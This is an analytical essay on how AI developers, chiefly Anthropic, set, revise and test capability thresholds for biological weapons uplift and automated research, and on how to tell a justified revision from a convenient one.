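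The missing confidence interval could be wide. Suppose, for example, that each group had ten people and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.3 to 3.0, which includes both 1.82 and 2. To distinguish 1.97 from 2, each group would need more than 7,000 people. A developer who wants to rule out a capability should therefore have to show that the upper end of the interval is below the threshold, so that a small, noisy trial doesn't count as much as a large one.

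Anthropic called both signals highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol and good written protocols may not lead to good laboratory work. It added that it might update the threshold. More generally, the company found that parts of CBRN-4 involved "fundamental epistemic uncertainty" (same document, quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release the next model, Opus 4.6, but argued that the company's process for such decisions was breaking down. In *Section 2*, an unofficial summary, hugobowne reports that participants using the later Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. If that figure is right, Mythos Preview passed the second of the two signals registered for Opus 4.5. A signal is a reason for concern but doesn't by itself mean that a model has crossed the threshold.

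By then Anthropic had changed its approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company still promises to keep at least its 2025 safeguards at the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

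Anthropic has also reworded the upper threshold twice.

| | May 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model does | "Substantially uplift" their work | "Significantly help" | Replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
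| Possible harm | Not stated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Not stated | Not stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

The latest version is clearer. It is stricter about weapons, covering less destructive ones than the April version did, but more lenient about how much help a model can give. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist, which is a much higher bar than giving significant help.

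The lower threshold is still vague. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's remark in April 2026 that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes it. In June 2026 Anthropic again noted uncertainty when it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, and the word "limited" is as open to judgment as "significant" was.

### Justified revision and moving the line

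A developer can have good reasons to change a threshold. A trial may contradict the panel's estimates, a test may become too easy, or the wording may turn out to cover the wrong thing. But a developer whose model is close to the threshold could give the same reasons to avoid crossing it.

The timing of a revision is the easiest thing to check. A revision deserves more trust if the developer proposes it before testing its next model than if it does so after seeing the score. It also deserves more trust if the same kind of evidence could have made the threshold stricter. A developer that loosens a threshold after a reassuring trial should be able to point to an earlier promise to tighten it after an alarming one.

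When models start to pass an easy test that a developer has used to rule out a capability, the test is becoming saturated and the developer needs a harder one. The developer also has to stop claiming that it has ruled out the capability, because the passing results are a warning that the models may have it.

The most informative check on a changed threshold is to apply the old and new versions to the same models and publish which models are above one but below the other. If the only such model is the one awaiting release, readers have good reason to be suspicious of the change.

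By these signs, Anthropic's May 2026 revision is a mixed case. The company announced in April that it would probably change the wording, published a marked-up copy and explained that it wanted the wording to match the intended threat more closely. The revision may well be justified, since the literal reading discussed earlier suggests that the old wording was too broad. But Anthropic wrote down what it meant by the threshold only after judging a new model against that meaning, when it should have done so before.

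An earlier change is easier to defend, even though it loosened a commitment that Anthropic had just missed. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It published the lapse, the change and the reason, so readers could dispute the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which reviewed 12 companies, reports that some commitments weakened without clear justification. Without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell such cases from legitimate adaptation.

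### How much to fix in advance

The main argument for fixing thresholds before testing is that commercial pressure peaks when a finished model is waiting for release. Two releases in April 2026 illustrate the difference a written threshold can make. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack, but triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, which had dropped its unfinished cyber category in February. Anthropic could still add safeguards, but no published rule required it to.

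The argument against a precise threshold is that nobody knows enough to choose the right one. A fixed score may become meaningless within a year, and the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on any single evaluation because one result is unlikely to be conclusive. A precise threshold can also put the developer at greater risk of a fine. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and a violation is easier to prove if the framework specifies a score of 75% than if it refers to "significant" help.

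These objections apply mostly to fixing a test score forever. A developer can still commit to a fixed question, tolerated risk and procedure for changing the threshold. Under one workable rule, a stricter threshold takes effect at once, while a looser one applies only to models the developer has not started to evaluate. Because this rule could let a mistaken threshold delay a useful model, an independent body should be able to grant exceptions and publish its reasons. McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers may change an interpretation after registering it if they acknowledge the change.

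The timing of the next review also matters. In 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. That trigger is useful but may come late. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to predict when a future model might reach an important threshold. A convener could schedule the next review several months before the predicted date, when its result would not yet determine what happens to a finished model.

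### When measurement should take over

Measured results should replace a panel's estimate once a study has measured the same quantity well enough. The study has to involve the same kind of people, the same baseline and a model comparable to the one under review, and its interval has to be narrow enough to fall on one side of the threshold. The trial with beginners met this standard for some questions about mid-2025 models in a supplied laboratory. A panel should now use the trial's results instead of guessing how often such beginners succeed. The panel still has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how well success in the laboratory carries over to producing a weapon.

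*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets out criteria for deciding whether an uplift study shows a material increase in danger. It covers scenarios with at least 100 casualties and compares the model with publicly available tools. It also criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's assessments for relying on experts' impressions without control groups or statistical thresholds fixed in advance. That criticism is fair for much red-teaming, but Anthropic's virology trial had both a control group and a threshold registered in advance. Applying the criteria still takes some judgment, because one requires users to succeed "with a given frequency" and a study can't determine how high that frequency should be.

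Expert judgment can also replace measurement when tests can no longer rule out a threshold. Anthropic could confidently rule out its threshold for automated research if a model scored below 0.6 on one set of AI research tasks, but Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. The company then relied partly on a survey of 18 of its own technical staff, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. Under the survey's rule, the result would still have counted towards ruling out the threshold if eight of them had thought so, as long as the median productivity gain stayed below threefold. The 18 staff knew the model well, but they were also judging their employer's product. A developer that relies on experts in this way should publish the same record as any other panel, including what the dissenters believed.
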